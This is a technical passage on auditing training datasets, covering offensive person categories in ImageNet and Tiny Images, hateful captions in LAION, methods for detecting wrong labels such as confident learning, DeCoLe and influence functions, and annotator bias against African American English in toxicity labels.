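The curators defend filtering on more practical grounds. They could trace particular harms to particular steps in the process and undo some of them. Some uses of person labels also seem worthwhile, such as detecting swimmers for a safety system. Yang and colleagues accept that a label with a "safe" name may still be impossible, useless or unethical to apply from a picture, and they want each application judged separately. They also question some of the 158 remaining labels, and wonder whether "basketball player" should become "person interacting with a basketball".

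The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear. To filter by imageability is largely to concede the point about physiognomy, since the filter removes categories that photographs can't show, even if their names are inoffensive. The two sides still disagree about labels such as "skier". Crawford and Paglen's argument is convincing for character, religion and social status, but much less so for an activity visible in the picture. Their more general claim, that no list is neutral, is a good reason to ask what a list is for, but it doesn't show that every list is equally bad.

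Crawford and Paglen also worry that deletion destroys evidence, because outsiders can no longer study the data older models learned from. The ImageNet team published the rejected category codes, which partly addresses this concern by keeping a record of the names without continuing to distribute the pictures.

In October 2019 the team said it would release its first updates by the end of that year. In August 2026, Yang and colleagues' project page on ImageNet's website had only the paper's abstract and links, with no description of the person categories. People had downloaded the full dataset for a decade before the changes, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a given copy is clean. An auditor can check a copy in a few minutes by comparing its category codes with the published unsafe list.

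### Tiny Images and Tencent ML-Images

Other datasets used the same WordNet nouns. One was 80 Million Tiny Images, which researchers at MIT and New York University introduced in 2006 with 79.3 million pictures in roughly 75,000 categories. According to Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist, sexist, vulgar labels*, they had entered more than 53,000 of the nouns into image searches. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, checked the category names and counted the pictures under offensive ones. Their results, as reported in VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, included nearly 2,000 images under a single racial slur, as well as the labels "rape suspect" and "child molester".

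After the press reported on the audit in the summer of 2020, the makers permanently withdrew the dataset, apologised, and asked researchers to delete their copies, though nobody could enforce the request. They said there were too many pictures to inspect, and that at 32 by 32 pixels people often couldn't tell what was in them (quoted in The Next Web, 2020).

Prabhu and Birhane had recommended removing only the offensive categories. Checking every name would have been a large job, because there were 75,000 nouns, about 26 times as many as ImageNet's students sorted. It would also have missed any offensive pictures under harmless names. In ImageNet's 1,000-category subset, Prabhu and Birhane used software to pick out suspect categories and then looked through them by hand. They found 62 pornographic or voyeuristic pictures, including some taken up women's skirts, in categories with harmless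 names such as "bikini" and "miniskirt".

They also compared ImageNet's unsafe list with the categories of Tencent ML-Images, a Chinese dataset of about 18 million pictures, and found at least 315 matches, including "bad person", "fornicatress" and "mamma's boy". The paper mistakenly describes the unsafe list as a list of categories that are hard to picture. Not all 315 matches are insults, because the unsafe list also covers sensitive words such as "orphan". The comparison is an easy way to check any dataset built on WordNet, but outsiders can't run it on private collections such as Google's JFT-300M, because they can't see its 18,000 or so categories.

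### Web captions as labels

Models that connect pictures with text, such as OpenAI's CLIP, use captions as labels instead of a list of categories. They learn to match each picture with its own caption rather than with the captions of other pictures. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion also learn from captioned pictures. The best-known public collections come from the non-profit LAION, which gathered links to pictures and their alt text from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Alt text is the description that a screen reader reads aloud to blind users. LAION-400M has about 400 million pairs, and LAION-2B-en has 2.32 billion in English.

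LAION kept an image-text pair if CLIP scored the two as a close enough match. Like ImageNet's workers, this filter checked whether the words fit the picture, so it did not remove insulting captions that fit.

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, ran 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en through pysentimiento, a program that estimates the probability that a text is hateful, aggressive or aimed at a particular group. It gave at least one of these a probability above 0.5 for 0.298 percent of the LAION-400M captions and 0.344 percent of the LAION-2B-en captions. They report a relative increase of about 12 percent, a cautious figure calculated from the ends of the two margins of error. The absolute increase is about 46 captions in every 100,000, but 0.344 percent of LAION-2B-en is still roughly 8 million captions.

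These figures depend on a single program. It gave a caption claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants a 0.90 probability of being hateful. Some readers would agree, and others would call the caption a hostile political headline. The researchers point out that nobody had tested how the program handles different varieties of English. An auditor who repeats the exercise should have people read a sample of the flagged captions to count false alarms, and a sample of the others to find what the program missed. The second sample has to be large, because if 0.3 percent of captions are hateful, a random thousand will contain about three.

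LAION provided a safety score for each picture, but the score was based only on the picture, not its caption. Among pictures in LAION-2B-en rated unsafe, pysentimiento flagged about 6 percent of the captions as hateful. Among those rated safe, it still flagged 0.24 percent, and some inoffensive pictures had captions about sexual violence against women. Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering on both pictures and text. They also recommend that dataset makers publish the raw scores, so that a developer building a tool to illustrate children's stories can set a stricter limit than one producing stock photographs. They warn that careless filters can remove the language of marginalised groups along with the abuse.

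### Does a larger dataset contain more hate?

Birhane and colleagues conclude that scale makes hateful content worse. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of scale, though, because LAION also lowered the minimum similarity score between image and text from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger dataset. They themselves suggest that the collectors may have drawn more heavily on poor-quality parts of Common Crawl.

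Size alone can't change the percentage of hateful captions, since a random tenth of a dataset should have about the same percentage as the whole. The percentage rises when collectors accept worse material to make the dataset bigger. That may well be common, but collectors can change how they choose material. The number of hateful captions will usually grow with the dataset even if the percentage doesn't. The researchers estimated that it rose from about 1.2 million to about 8 million.

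Evidence from trained models is mixed. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), a related audit, found that models labeled Black men "criminal" more often when the training data grew from LAION-400M to LAION-2B-en. *DataComp* (2023), a project for testing ways to filter web data, reported that its models classed at most 0.1 percent of human faces in any group as non-human. The two results are compatible because "criminal" is a human category. The DataComp models also misclassified about a fifth of the Black men in one set of photographs as women. A better test of scale would be to build a small and a large dataset by identical rules and train the same model on each.

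### Skewed captions and cleaned releases

Removing hateful captions still leaves skews that an auditor can find only by comparing groups. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to find people in the whole dataset and label almost 200 million of them by apparent gender and race. They then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime. Relative to their share of the whole dataset, people who looked Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often in pictures with these captions, people who looked Black appeared 51 percent more often, and people who looked White appeared 22 percent less often. Many of these captions may accurately describe news photographs, and a hate speech filter is not designed to remove such captions.

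Models pick up such patterns. The researchers took over 2,000 words for people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and calculated how often the matching pictures showed women rather than men. They compared this with how strongly CLIP associated each word with women, and with how often Stable Diffusion drew a woman for it. A linear fit to the figures from the data explained roughly 60 to 70 percent of the variation between words in the models' gender bias. This is a correlation, so rebalancing the captions might not remove that much of the bias. The results for race were inconclusive, because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't White.

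To measure the skew, Girrbach and colleagues had to classify people by their looks, the practice that Crawford and Paglen object to. When two people labelled the race of the same faces, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.65, and the software agreed with people about as well. Such labels are good enough for comparing large groups but too unreliable for conclusions about one person. The researchers release the race and gender labels only on request and under conditions, which seems a reasonable compromise.

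LAION withdrew its largest collection, LAION-5B, in 2023 after researchers reported harmful content in it, and released a cleaned version in 2024. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) examined faces from the cleaned version. Depending on the software used, an estimated 57 to just over 70 percent of the faces were male, and about half or more were White. Men appeared with angry expressions more often than chance would predict, and women with happy ones. The finding about emotions is the least certain, because the software that classified expressions was only 66 percent accurate on its own test and might be biased toward labeling men as angry. The study didn't examine captions, so it doesn't show how many hateful ones remain.

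A dataset made of links decays quickly. Out of about a million links, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues could still retrieve 46 percent of the pictures. Girrbach and colleagues used a copy of LAION-400M they had downloaded in September 2022, when 91 percent of the pictures were available. Someone who wants to know what a particular model learned should ask its developer for the copy used in training, because a fresh download could be missing half the pictures.

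## Finding wrong labels

Once the list of categories is sound, an auditor still has to find the examples that annotators put in the wrong category. The surest way is to check every label. Larson and Leach (2026) did this in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* for 400,000 scanned pages in a standard test of document classification. Few auditors have the resources for that, so most use software to pick out suspicious labels and have people check only those. Most of this software relies on a model trained on the same labels it is meant to check. This works well for scattered errors but poorly for errors that follow a pattern the model can learn.

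### Confident learning, step by step

Confident learning finds likely errors by comparing each label with the probabilities a model gives to the possible labels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) described the method in *Confident Learning* and released it as a free software package, cleanlab. Researchers later used the method to look for errors in the test sets of ten well-known benchmarks.

The auditor first gets *out-of-sample* probabilities, because a model trained on a comment may have memorised its label. The auditor splits the data into four parts, trains a model on three of them, and uses it to predict the labels of the fourth. After four rounds of this *cross-validation*, every comment has a probability from a model that wasn't trained on it. Here are invented results for ten comments, though a real dataset would need far more.

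| Comment | Label | p(toxic) | p(fine) | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | toxic | 0.90 | 0.10 | toxic |
| 2 | toxic | 0.80 | 0.20 | toxic |
| 3 | toxic | 0.90 | 0.10 | toxic |
| 4 | toxic | 0.75 | 0.25 | toxic |
| 5 | toxic | 0.20 | 0.80 | fine |
| 6 | fine | 0.10 | 0.90 | fine |
| 7 | fine | 0.10 | 0.90 | fine |
| 8 | fine | 0.20 | 0.80 | fine |
| 9 | fine | 0.40 | 0.60 | neither |
| 10 | fine | 0.75 | 0.25 | toxic |

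The last column depends on a threshold for each class. The threshold for class j is the model's average confidence in j over the examples labelled j:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j}\hat{p}(j \mid x)$$

where X_j is the set of examples with that label. For "toxic" this is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.90 + 0.75 + 0.20) / 5 = 0.71, and for "fine" it is 0.69. A comment probably belongs to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches both thresholds, the higher probability wins. Comment 9 reaches neither, so the method leaves it out.

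The next step is to count the comments by their given label and their likely class.

| | Likely toxic | Likely fine |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled toxic | 4 | 1 |
| Labelled fine | 1 | 3 |

The table covers only nine of the ten comments, so the method rescales each row to match the number of comments with that label. The first row already adds up to five. The second adds up to four, so its counts become 1.25 and 3.75. The estimated number of errors is 1 + 1.25 = 2.25 out of ten comments, or 22.5 percent.

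The auditor reviews comments 5 and 10 in order of *margin*, starting with the lowest. A comment's margin is the probability of its given label minus the highest probability of any other label. Comment 5 comes first because its margin is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60, while comment 10's is −0.50.

Northcutt and colleagues delete the flagged examples and retrain without them. An auditor should have people read them instead, because the model may be wrong. Comment 5, for example, could be an insult in words the model had rarely seen. Mixing in some unflagged comments without telling the reviewers which are which also helps, since people who know that software flagged a label may be too ready to change it.

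Using a separate threshold for each class matters most when one class is rare. Suppose only 2 percent of comments are toxic, and the model's average predicted probability of "toxic" is 0.30 for comments labelled toxic, while its average predicted probability of "fine" is 0.95 for comments labelled fine. Confident learning uses these averages as thresholds, so it flags a comment labelled fine that has a 0.35 probability of being toxic. A rule that flagged a label only when another label was more probable would miss this comment, because its probability of being fine is 0.65.

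The counts can also reveal problems with the categories. In ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labelled "projectile", which is the parent category of "missile". They also found two categories for the maillot, a type of swimsuit. Changing individual labels would do little good in these cases until the list of categories is corrected.

### When annotators mislabel a whole group

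Confident learning assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. A leopard is more likely to be mislabelled as a jaguar than as a bathtub, but these chances are the same for every picture of a leopard. Under this assumption, Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every error if two conditions hold. Examples of a class must receive that class's label at a higher rate than examples of any other class receive it, and the model's probabilities must be accurate enough to fall on the correct side of the method's thresholds.

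Biased noise violates the assumption. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 harmless and 100 toxic comments in a majority dialect, all labelled correctly. It also has 100 of each in a minority dialect, but annotators wrongly labelled 40 of the harmless ones toxic. A well-fitted model will reproduce this bias, assigning a 0.4 probability of being toxic to every harmless comment in the minority dialect, 0 to harmless comments in the majority dialect, and 1 to truly toxic comments.

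The thresholds are 0.90 for "toxic" and 0.98 for "fine". The 40 mislabelled comments score 0.4 and 0.6, below both thresholds, so confident learning reports no errors. Cross-validation doesn't help, because all four parts of the data have the same bias.

The result can be even worse. Suppose annotators had labelled 80 of the 100 harmless comments toxic, and the model's predictions on real abuse were uncertain enough to lower the toxic threshold to 0.75. The model would give all 100 comments a 0.8 probability of being toxic, so the software would accept the 80 wrong labels and flag the 20 right ones as errors. A developer who deleted flagged comments automatically would remove the only accurate labels for these comments.

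### Decoupled Confident Learning

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky propose *Decoupled Confident Learning*, or DeCoLe, which trains one model per group and calculates the thresholds within each group. In the example, the minority dialect gets thresholds of 0.83 for "toxic" and 0.60 for "fine". The 40 mislabelled comments have a 0.60 probability of being fine, so they just reach the second threshold and DeCoLe flags all of them. But if the model's estimates were scattered evenly around 0.60, about half of the 40 would fall below it.

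Testing a method like DeCoLe requires an unusual dataset, with ordinary labels, more reliable labels to check them against, and a record of which group each example concerns. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky used a hate speech dataset with all three. They report that DeCoLe found more of the wrong labels than earlier methods did and improved detection for every group, with the largest gain for the type of error that most affected certain groups. To their knowledge, this was the first such test under biased noise, so the evidence comes from one kind of data.

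DeCoLe requires the auditor to know which group each example belongs to, and many datasets don't record this. It also handles only two possible labels. Splitting the data by group leaves small groups with little training data, which could make their models too weak to spot errors. The proof that DeCoLe finds every error assumes that annotators mislabel fewer than half of the true positives and fewer than half of the true negatives in each group. If they labelled every harmless comment in a dialect toxic, even a model trained on that dialect alone would have no correctly labelled harmless comments to learn from.

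Errors may also depend on something narrower than the group, such as a single idiom that annotators misread. Splitting the data by dialect leaves that idiom as consistently mislabelled as before. An auditor who suspects this could search for the idiom and read the comments that contain it.

### Influence functions

Another approach starts from the model's mistakes and traces them back to the training examples that contributed to them. An *influence function* estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for more or less, without training the model again. For training example j and test example k, the formula is

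$$\frac{dL_k}{d\epsilon_j} \approx -\nabla L_k^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L_j$$

L_k is the loss on test example k, L_j is the loss on training example j, and ε_j is the extra weight given to j. The gradient ∇L_j lists how much the loss on j changes as each parameter changes. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. Multiplying ∇L_j by the inverse of H estimates how far the parameters would move if j had more weight. The gradient for k then converts that movement into a change in the test loss. A positive score means that the training example makes the test prediction worse.

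If a model has a single parameter, the test gradient is 2, the curvature is 4 and the training gradient is −1, then the score is −2 × ¼ × (−1) = 0.5. Adding 0.01 to the weight of that training example would therefore raise the test loss by about 0.005. The same calculation estimates how one label affects fairness if the test loss is replaced with a gap between groups.

The formula takes a lot of computation because the Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a network with 11 million parameters, which is small by current standards, the Hessian would contain about 121 trillion numbers. Researchers therefore use approximations, and their choice affects how many errors they find. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) calculated scores where the validation loss is flat, meaning that small changes in the parameters barely affect it. These scores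 found mislabelled examples better than several established estimates at every noise level tested.

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tested the approach on handwritten fours and nines from MNIST, a standard collection of digits. They relabelled 20 percent of the nines as fours and trained a small network on the result. They then averaged each training image's influence over all the test images that the network misclassified. Flagging every image with a score above 0.5 caught almost 90 percent of the false labels and only 0.40 percent of the correct ones, which means about 96 percent of the flagged labels were wrong.

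The approach worked less well on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues relabelled 20 percent of the scans showing fluid around the lungs as healthy. They used a much larger network and calculated the Hessian only for its last layer. False labels still tended to have higher scores, but many correct labels had high scores too. For one misdiagnosed scan, three of the ten most harmful training images had false labels. The researchers consider this more than chance would produce, but the evidence is weak. If a fifth of all the training labels had been false, ten images picked at random would include at least three false ones about a third of the time.

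Both experiments also used correct test labels, which determine what counts as a mistake. If the test labels had the same bias as the training labels, a correct prediction could count as an error, and the training examples that led to it would look harmful. Influence functions therefore need trustworthy test labels, preferably checked by people who know the groups concerned. Both experiments flipped labels at random within one class, so neither tested bias against a group within a class.

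### Watching the loss and margin during training

Tracking how the model handles each label during training takes fewer resources. Networks usually learn patterns that many examples share before they memorise the exceptions, so the loss on a wrong label tends to stay high for longer. The *logit margin* gives a similar signal. It is the highest raw score for any label other than the recorded one, minus the recorded label's raw score. Raw scores are the model's outputs before it converts them to probabilities. A positive margin means that the model scored another label higher.

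*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared these signals with confident learning in 17 tests on images and tabular data. Each method flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels, and its score was the share of wrong labels it missed. These are the results for four image datasets with naturally occurring errors. CIFAR-10N is a set of small pictures with two sets of labels from crowd workers, and the others show clothes and food.

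| Dataset | Wrong labels | Missed by final loss | Missed by averaged margin | Missed by confident learning | Missed by its best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, better labels | 9% | 33.9% | 23.4% | 52.5% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10N, worse labels | 40% | 15.8% | 12.6% | 27.8% | 15.9% |
| Clothing1M | 38% | 32.3% | 28.4% | 41.6% | 33.1% |
| Food-101N | 19% | 43.8% | 35.1% | 66.3% | 44.0% |

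To get the averaged margin, the researchers averaged the model's probabilities over every pass through the training data and then calculated the margin. It ranked near the top in all 17 tests, though other methods narrowly beat it in some. The comparison is slightly unfair to confident learning, which also determines how many labels to flag. When Pickler and colleagues used confident learning's number for both methods, the averaged margin still missed fewer errors. On Food-101N it missed 40.5 percent of them, against 68.1 percent for confident learning, but the difference on Clothing1M was only two percentage points.

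They also found that cross-validation usually wasn't worth using. Each model in cross-validation learns from less data, and the separate models' probabilities may not be comparable. The main exception was when a model had memorised its wrong labels. On a dataset for recognising human activities, with 20 percent of the labels flipped, comparing labels with the model's final predictions missed 57 percent of the errors without cross-validation and 26 percent with it. But averaging the margin over a single training run missed only 8 percent.

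A developer who wants to check labels this way should record the probabilities during training, because the final model's probabilities may no longer reveal the wrong labels. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained an image model on CIFAR-10N with 39.4 percent of the labels wrong. After two passes through the data, the model's predictions disagreed with 39.5 percent of the labels, but after 40 passes they disagreed with only 0.6 percent, because the model had learned nearly all the errors.

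The researchers also propose a *label-swap audit* for auditors who have only the finished model and its training data. When a model fits a wrong label, the example's gradient shrinks but largely keeps its pattern, meaning which parameters it would change and in what proportion. The audit compares this pattern with the average pattern for each class, relabels the example as the other class with the closest average pattern, and flags the example if the new label fits better.

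Li, Fan and colleagues compared methods by *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5. On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, the AUC was 0.73 to 0.76 for the loss, the size of the gradient and each example's influence on itself, and 0.94 to 0.96 for the researchers' new score. Across 11 noisy settings, confident learning had a slightly higher AUC than the label-swap audit (0.969 against 0.958), but it needed four extra models and took about 23 minutes instead of 14 seconds. Also, a smaller share of the labels it flagged were wrong (85 against 94 percent).

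Confident learning therefore looks weak in one comparison and strong in the other. The studies used different models and measures. Li, Fan and colleagues also started from a network already trained on ImageNet, which probably gave confident learning better probabilities. Auditors should test a method on the data they are auditing before relying on a published ranking.

None of these scores is reliable where most labels are wrong. One class in the checked part of Clothing1M had 1,185 wrong labels and only 149 right ones, and most of the methods did no better on it than random selection.

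### Results on real errors in documents

Planted errors can make a detector look better than it is. Larson and Leach could test confident learning on natural errors because people had already reviewed all 40,000 pages of the RVL-CDIP test set and found that 11.8 percent had a wrong or doubtful label. They ran confident learning with 11 models, and it estimated that 2.0 to 6.0 percent of the labels were wrong, depending on the model. Of the labels it flagged, 40 to 57 percent were wrong, but it found only 10.5 to 22.8 percent of all the wrong ones.

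The most accurate model found the fewest errors, possibly because it was better at learning the annotators' mistakes. The dataset's makers never published definitions of its 16 categories, so Larson and Leach judged the labels by definitions added later. Some of the errors probably came from annotators who consistently understood "letter" or "budget" differently, and a model trained on thousands of their labels would make the same choices. Reviewers found 30.7 percent of the "letter" labels wrong, and confident learning caught only an eighth of these.

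Duplicates may also have hidden some errors. About 35 percent of the test pages had a copy or near-copy in the training set. If both copies had the same wrong label, the model had in effect been trained on the test page, so its probabilities were not truly out-of-sample. Before splitting data for cross-validation, an auditor should find the duplicates and keep each page in the same part as its copies.

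Even so, the ranking would save reviewers a lot of time. Checking the 4,719 most suspicious pages, the same number as had wrong labels, would have uncovered about 1,600 to 1,900 errors, compared with about 560 in a random selection of the same size. Confident learning is more useful for deciding what to read first than for estimating how many errors a dataset has.

### Language models as checkers

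A language model can also check labels. The auditor gives it an example and the list of categories, and flags the label if the model picks a different category. The model is less likely to have learned the annotators' habits than one trained on their labels, although a public dataset may have been in its training data.

Larson and Leach's results show roughly how well some language models would do as label checkers, though they didn't test models in that role. They had Meta's Llama 4 Maverick classify about 38,400 pages from the extracted text, without any training on the dataset. With a prompt tailored to the collection, its answers matched 73.8 percent of the original labels and 80.4 percent of those the reviewers had accepted. One can work out from these figures how many wrong labels the model disagreed with.

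| Checker | Labels flagged | Flagged labels that were wrong | Wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning, 11 models | 2–7% | 40–57% | 11–23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, tailored prompt | 26% | 34% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, category names only | 32% | 28% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B, category names only | 43% | 21% | 77% |

The language models would have found far more of the errors, but they would also have raised many more false alarms. Finding three quarters of the wrong labels isn't impressive in itself, since a checker that picked one of the 16 categories at random would disagree with almost every label, right or wrong. With the tailored prompt, about one in three of the labels that Llama 4 Maverick flagged was wrong, compared with one in eight for pages chosen at random. An auditor could start with labels that both methods flag and then work through those flagged by only one.

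These models classified documents from text alone, and newer ones may do better. Toxicity is harder to classify because language models' answers vary with the version of the task, as Reiter and colleagues found, and may reflect the same prejudices as the annotators' labels. The auditor should check a model's answers against human labels for each group before relying on them.

### How to judge a detector

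Two measures describe how well a detector works. *Precision* is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and *recall* is the share of wrong labels that the detector flags. Precision is fairly easy to measure because reviewers can check a random sample of the flagged labels. Recall is harder to measure because it depends on wrong labels that nobody has found yet.

Auditors often estimate recall by planting errors. They take examples whose labels people have already confirmed, change some of the labels, train the model on the altered data and count how many of the changes the detector flags. They have to change the labels before training because most detection methods depend on what the model learned. With 100 planted errors in a group and a measured recall of 80 percent, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points.

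The planted errors should resemble the ones the auditor is worried about, because random changes are too easy to find. In a test with 1,000 classes, many of them species, the label-swap audit caught 97 percent of labels that the researchers had changed to a random species but only 49 percent of those changed to a related one. An auditor worried about bias should relabel harmless comments from one group as toxic and leave the other groups' labels unchanged. The auditor should also raise the number of changes in steps to find the point at which the detector stops detecting them.

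Planting wrong labels only tests for the kinds of error the auditor has thought of. To find other kinds, reviewers should also read a random sample of the unflagged labels, with enough examples from each group. In the following invented example, the overall figures are misleading.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong labels | 450 | 200 | 650 |
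| Flagged | 500 | 50 | 550 |
| Flagged and wrong | 360 | 20 | 380 |
| Precision | 72% | 40% | 69% |
| Recall | 80% | 10% | 58% |

Overall, the detector finds more than half of the errors, and over two thirds of its flags are right. But correcting the flagged labels would reduce group A's error rate from 5 to 1 percent, and group B's only from 20 to 18 percent. Group B's labels start out four times as likely to be wrong as group A's, and would end up 18 times as likely. A random sample of 200 unflagged comments from each group would reveal the problem, because about 38 of group B's labels would be wrong and only about 2 of group A's.

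A detector can also estimate the total number of errors accurately and still be bad at finding them. Li, Fan and colleagues point out that when the estimate is the share of labels flagged, it equals the true error rate multiplied by recall and divided by precision. A detector with 40 percent precision and 40 percent recall would get the total exactly right, even though 60 percent of its flags were false alarms and it missed 60 percent of the errors.

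## Testing toxicity labels for bias against dialects and groups

When most annotators misread a dialect, a model trained on their labels will learn the same mistakes, and most error detectors will miss them. Researchers have looked for this problem mainly in toxicity labels on tweets written in *African American English* (AAE), a variety of English common among African Americans but not limited to them. In AAE, "his ass" can simply mean "him". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reported that Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's parent company, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95 percent and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6 percent. The paper also tested whether the problem starts with the annotators.

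### How labels, models and annotators treat AAE

Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled. The smaller has about 25,000 tweets labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "neither", and Kern and colleagues later took their tweets from it. The larger has about 100,000 tweets labelled "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or "none". Neither collection records dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated it with a model that had learned which words are typical of tweets from areas with many Black or many White residents.

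They first checked whether the labels were correlated with dialect. The estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations with the hate speech labels were much weaker (−0.06 and 0.14), so dialect was mainly associated with the milder labels.

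They then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its mistakes on African American English (AAE) with those on "white-aligned" English, meaning tweets with words typical of White areas.

| | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: non-offensive tweets called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Smaller collection: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Larger collection: non-abusive tweets called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
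| Larger collection: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The classifier trained on the smaller collection labelled almost half of the non-offensive AAE tweets offensive, yet it was more accurate on AAE than on white-aligned English. Annotators had labelled nearly all the AAE tweets in this collection offensive, so a classifier could be right most of the time by labelling every AAE tweet offensive.

The classifiers behaved similarly on tweets from outside the two collections. The one trained on the smaller collection gave AAE tweets an average 38.7 percent probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5 percent for white-aligned tweets. On tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey, the averages were 20.0 percent for African American users and 13.5 percent for White users.

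Finally, Sap and colleagues had new workers rate 1,351 of the tweets. One group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw its estimated dialect and was told to treat this as a clue to the author's race. A third was told to think about the author's likely race. The researchers scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. When asked whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone, workers who saw only the tweet averaged 0.55, while those who also saw the dialect averaged 0.44. Telling workers to think about the author's likely race had the same effect. Workers were less likely to say that a tweet offended them personally. Those who saw only the tweet averaged 0.33 on this question, and only the instruction to think about race clearly lowered the average, to 0.25.

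### Which of these results hold up

The correlations are the weakest evidence of bias among annotators. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and they acknowledge that checking this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms. Even if the assumption holds for Twitter as a whole, it may fail for these collections. The makers of the smaller one searched for tweets containing words from a list of hate speech terms. AAE speakers use some of these words casually, so the search picked up many AAE tweets, especially ones with words many people find offensive. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that 97 percent of the AAE tweets in the smaller collection's test set had a toxic label, compared with 71 percent in the larger collection's.

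Inferring dialect from words can also bias the comparison. If a swearword raises both the estimated probability of AAE and the chance of an "offensive" label, the estimate and the label will correlate even if annotators treat both dialects alike. The comparison by self-reported race avoids this problem, and the gap there is smaller but still substantial.

The false positive rates don't depend on the assumption of equal toxicity, because they cover only tweets that the annotators considered harmless. By Xia and colleagues' count, the smaller collection's test set had only 49 such tweets in AAE, which would give the 46.3 percent rate a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is still far above 9.0 percent, and the larger collection, where more AAE tweets were labeled harmless, shows a similar gap. These rates show that the classifiers treat AAE speakers worse, but they don't prove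 that the labels were wrong, because a classifier trained on AAE tweets that are almost all labeled "offensive" will learn to associate AAE with offensiveness even if every label is correct.

Only the relabelling experiment tests the annotators directly. Workers rated the same tweets under each set of instructions, so the change in ratings can't be explained by how the tweets were chosen or by a real difference between dialects. But 75 percent of the workers were White, and some may have given lower ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also can't show that 0.44 is the right score. Ratings from AAE speakers would be a better standard.

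Other research supports the finding that trained classifiers flag AAE more often. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained simple classifiers on five Twitter datasets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. They ran each classifier on tweets by people who wrote mostly in AAE or mostly in white-aligned English.

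| Who labelled the training tweets | Label predicted | AAE users' tweets | White-aligned users' tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Feminist and anti-racist activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Crowd workers (smaller collection) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Crowd workers (larger collection) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

A classifier trained on activists' labels flagged AAE tweets about twice as often as the other group's tweets, so the activists' expertise in recognising abuse did not remove the gap. The only significant difference in the opposite direction was for racism, and the classifier that showed it labelled well under 1 percent of either group's tweets as racist.

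To see whether a few words explained the gaps, Davidson and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained the same word. Most gaps shrank, and some reversed. Among tweets containing a reclaimed form of the n-word, the classifier trained on the smaller collection predicted hate speech for 58 percent of AAE users' tweets and 65 percent of white-aligned users' tweets. But among tweets containing "bitch", the classifier trained on the larger collection predicted hate speech 2.7 times as often for AAE users as for white-aligned users.

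Two conclusions hold despite these objections. Classifiers trained on these datasets flag AAE more often, and annotators judge AAE more harshly when they aren't told that it is AAE. It is still unclear how much of the classifiers' behaviour comes from the annotators and how much from the choice of tweets.

### How annotators' beliefs affect their ratings

The relabelling experiment showed that information about the author changes ratings, but not which annotators are most likely to misjudge a post. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, then asked about their politics and beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black but had no swearing, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Five were harmless posts in AAE, and five contained swearing but were neither anti-Black nor in AAE.

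Annotators' beliefs strongly predicted how offensive they found the anti-Black posts. The more they agreed with statements that deny racial inequality or express resentment of minorities, the less offensive they found the posts (a correlation of −0.51). Conservatives also found them less offensive (−0.37), while people who thought that hate speech does serious harm found them more offensive (0.45). On average, Black annotators rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and White annotators rated them 3.59.

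Annotators differed much less over the AAE posts. Those with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call these posts racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, so these beliefs accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation. No belief or identity clearly predicted how offensive annotators found the AAE posts, and Black and White annotators did not differ significantly.

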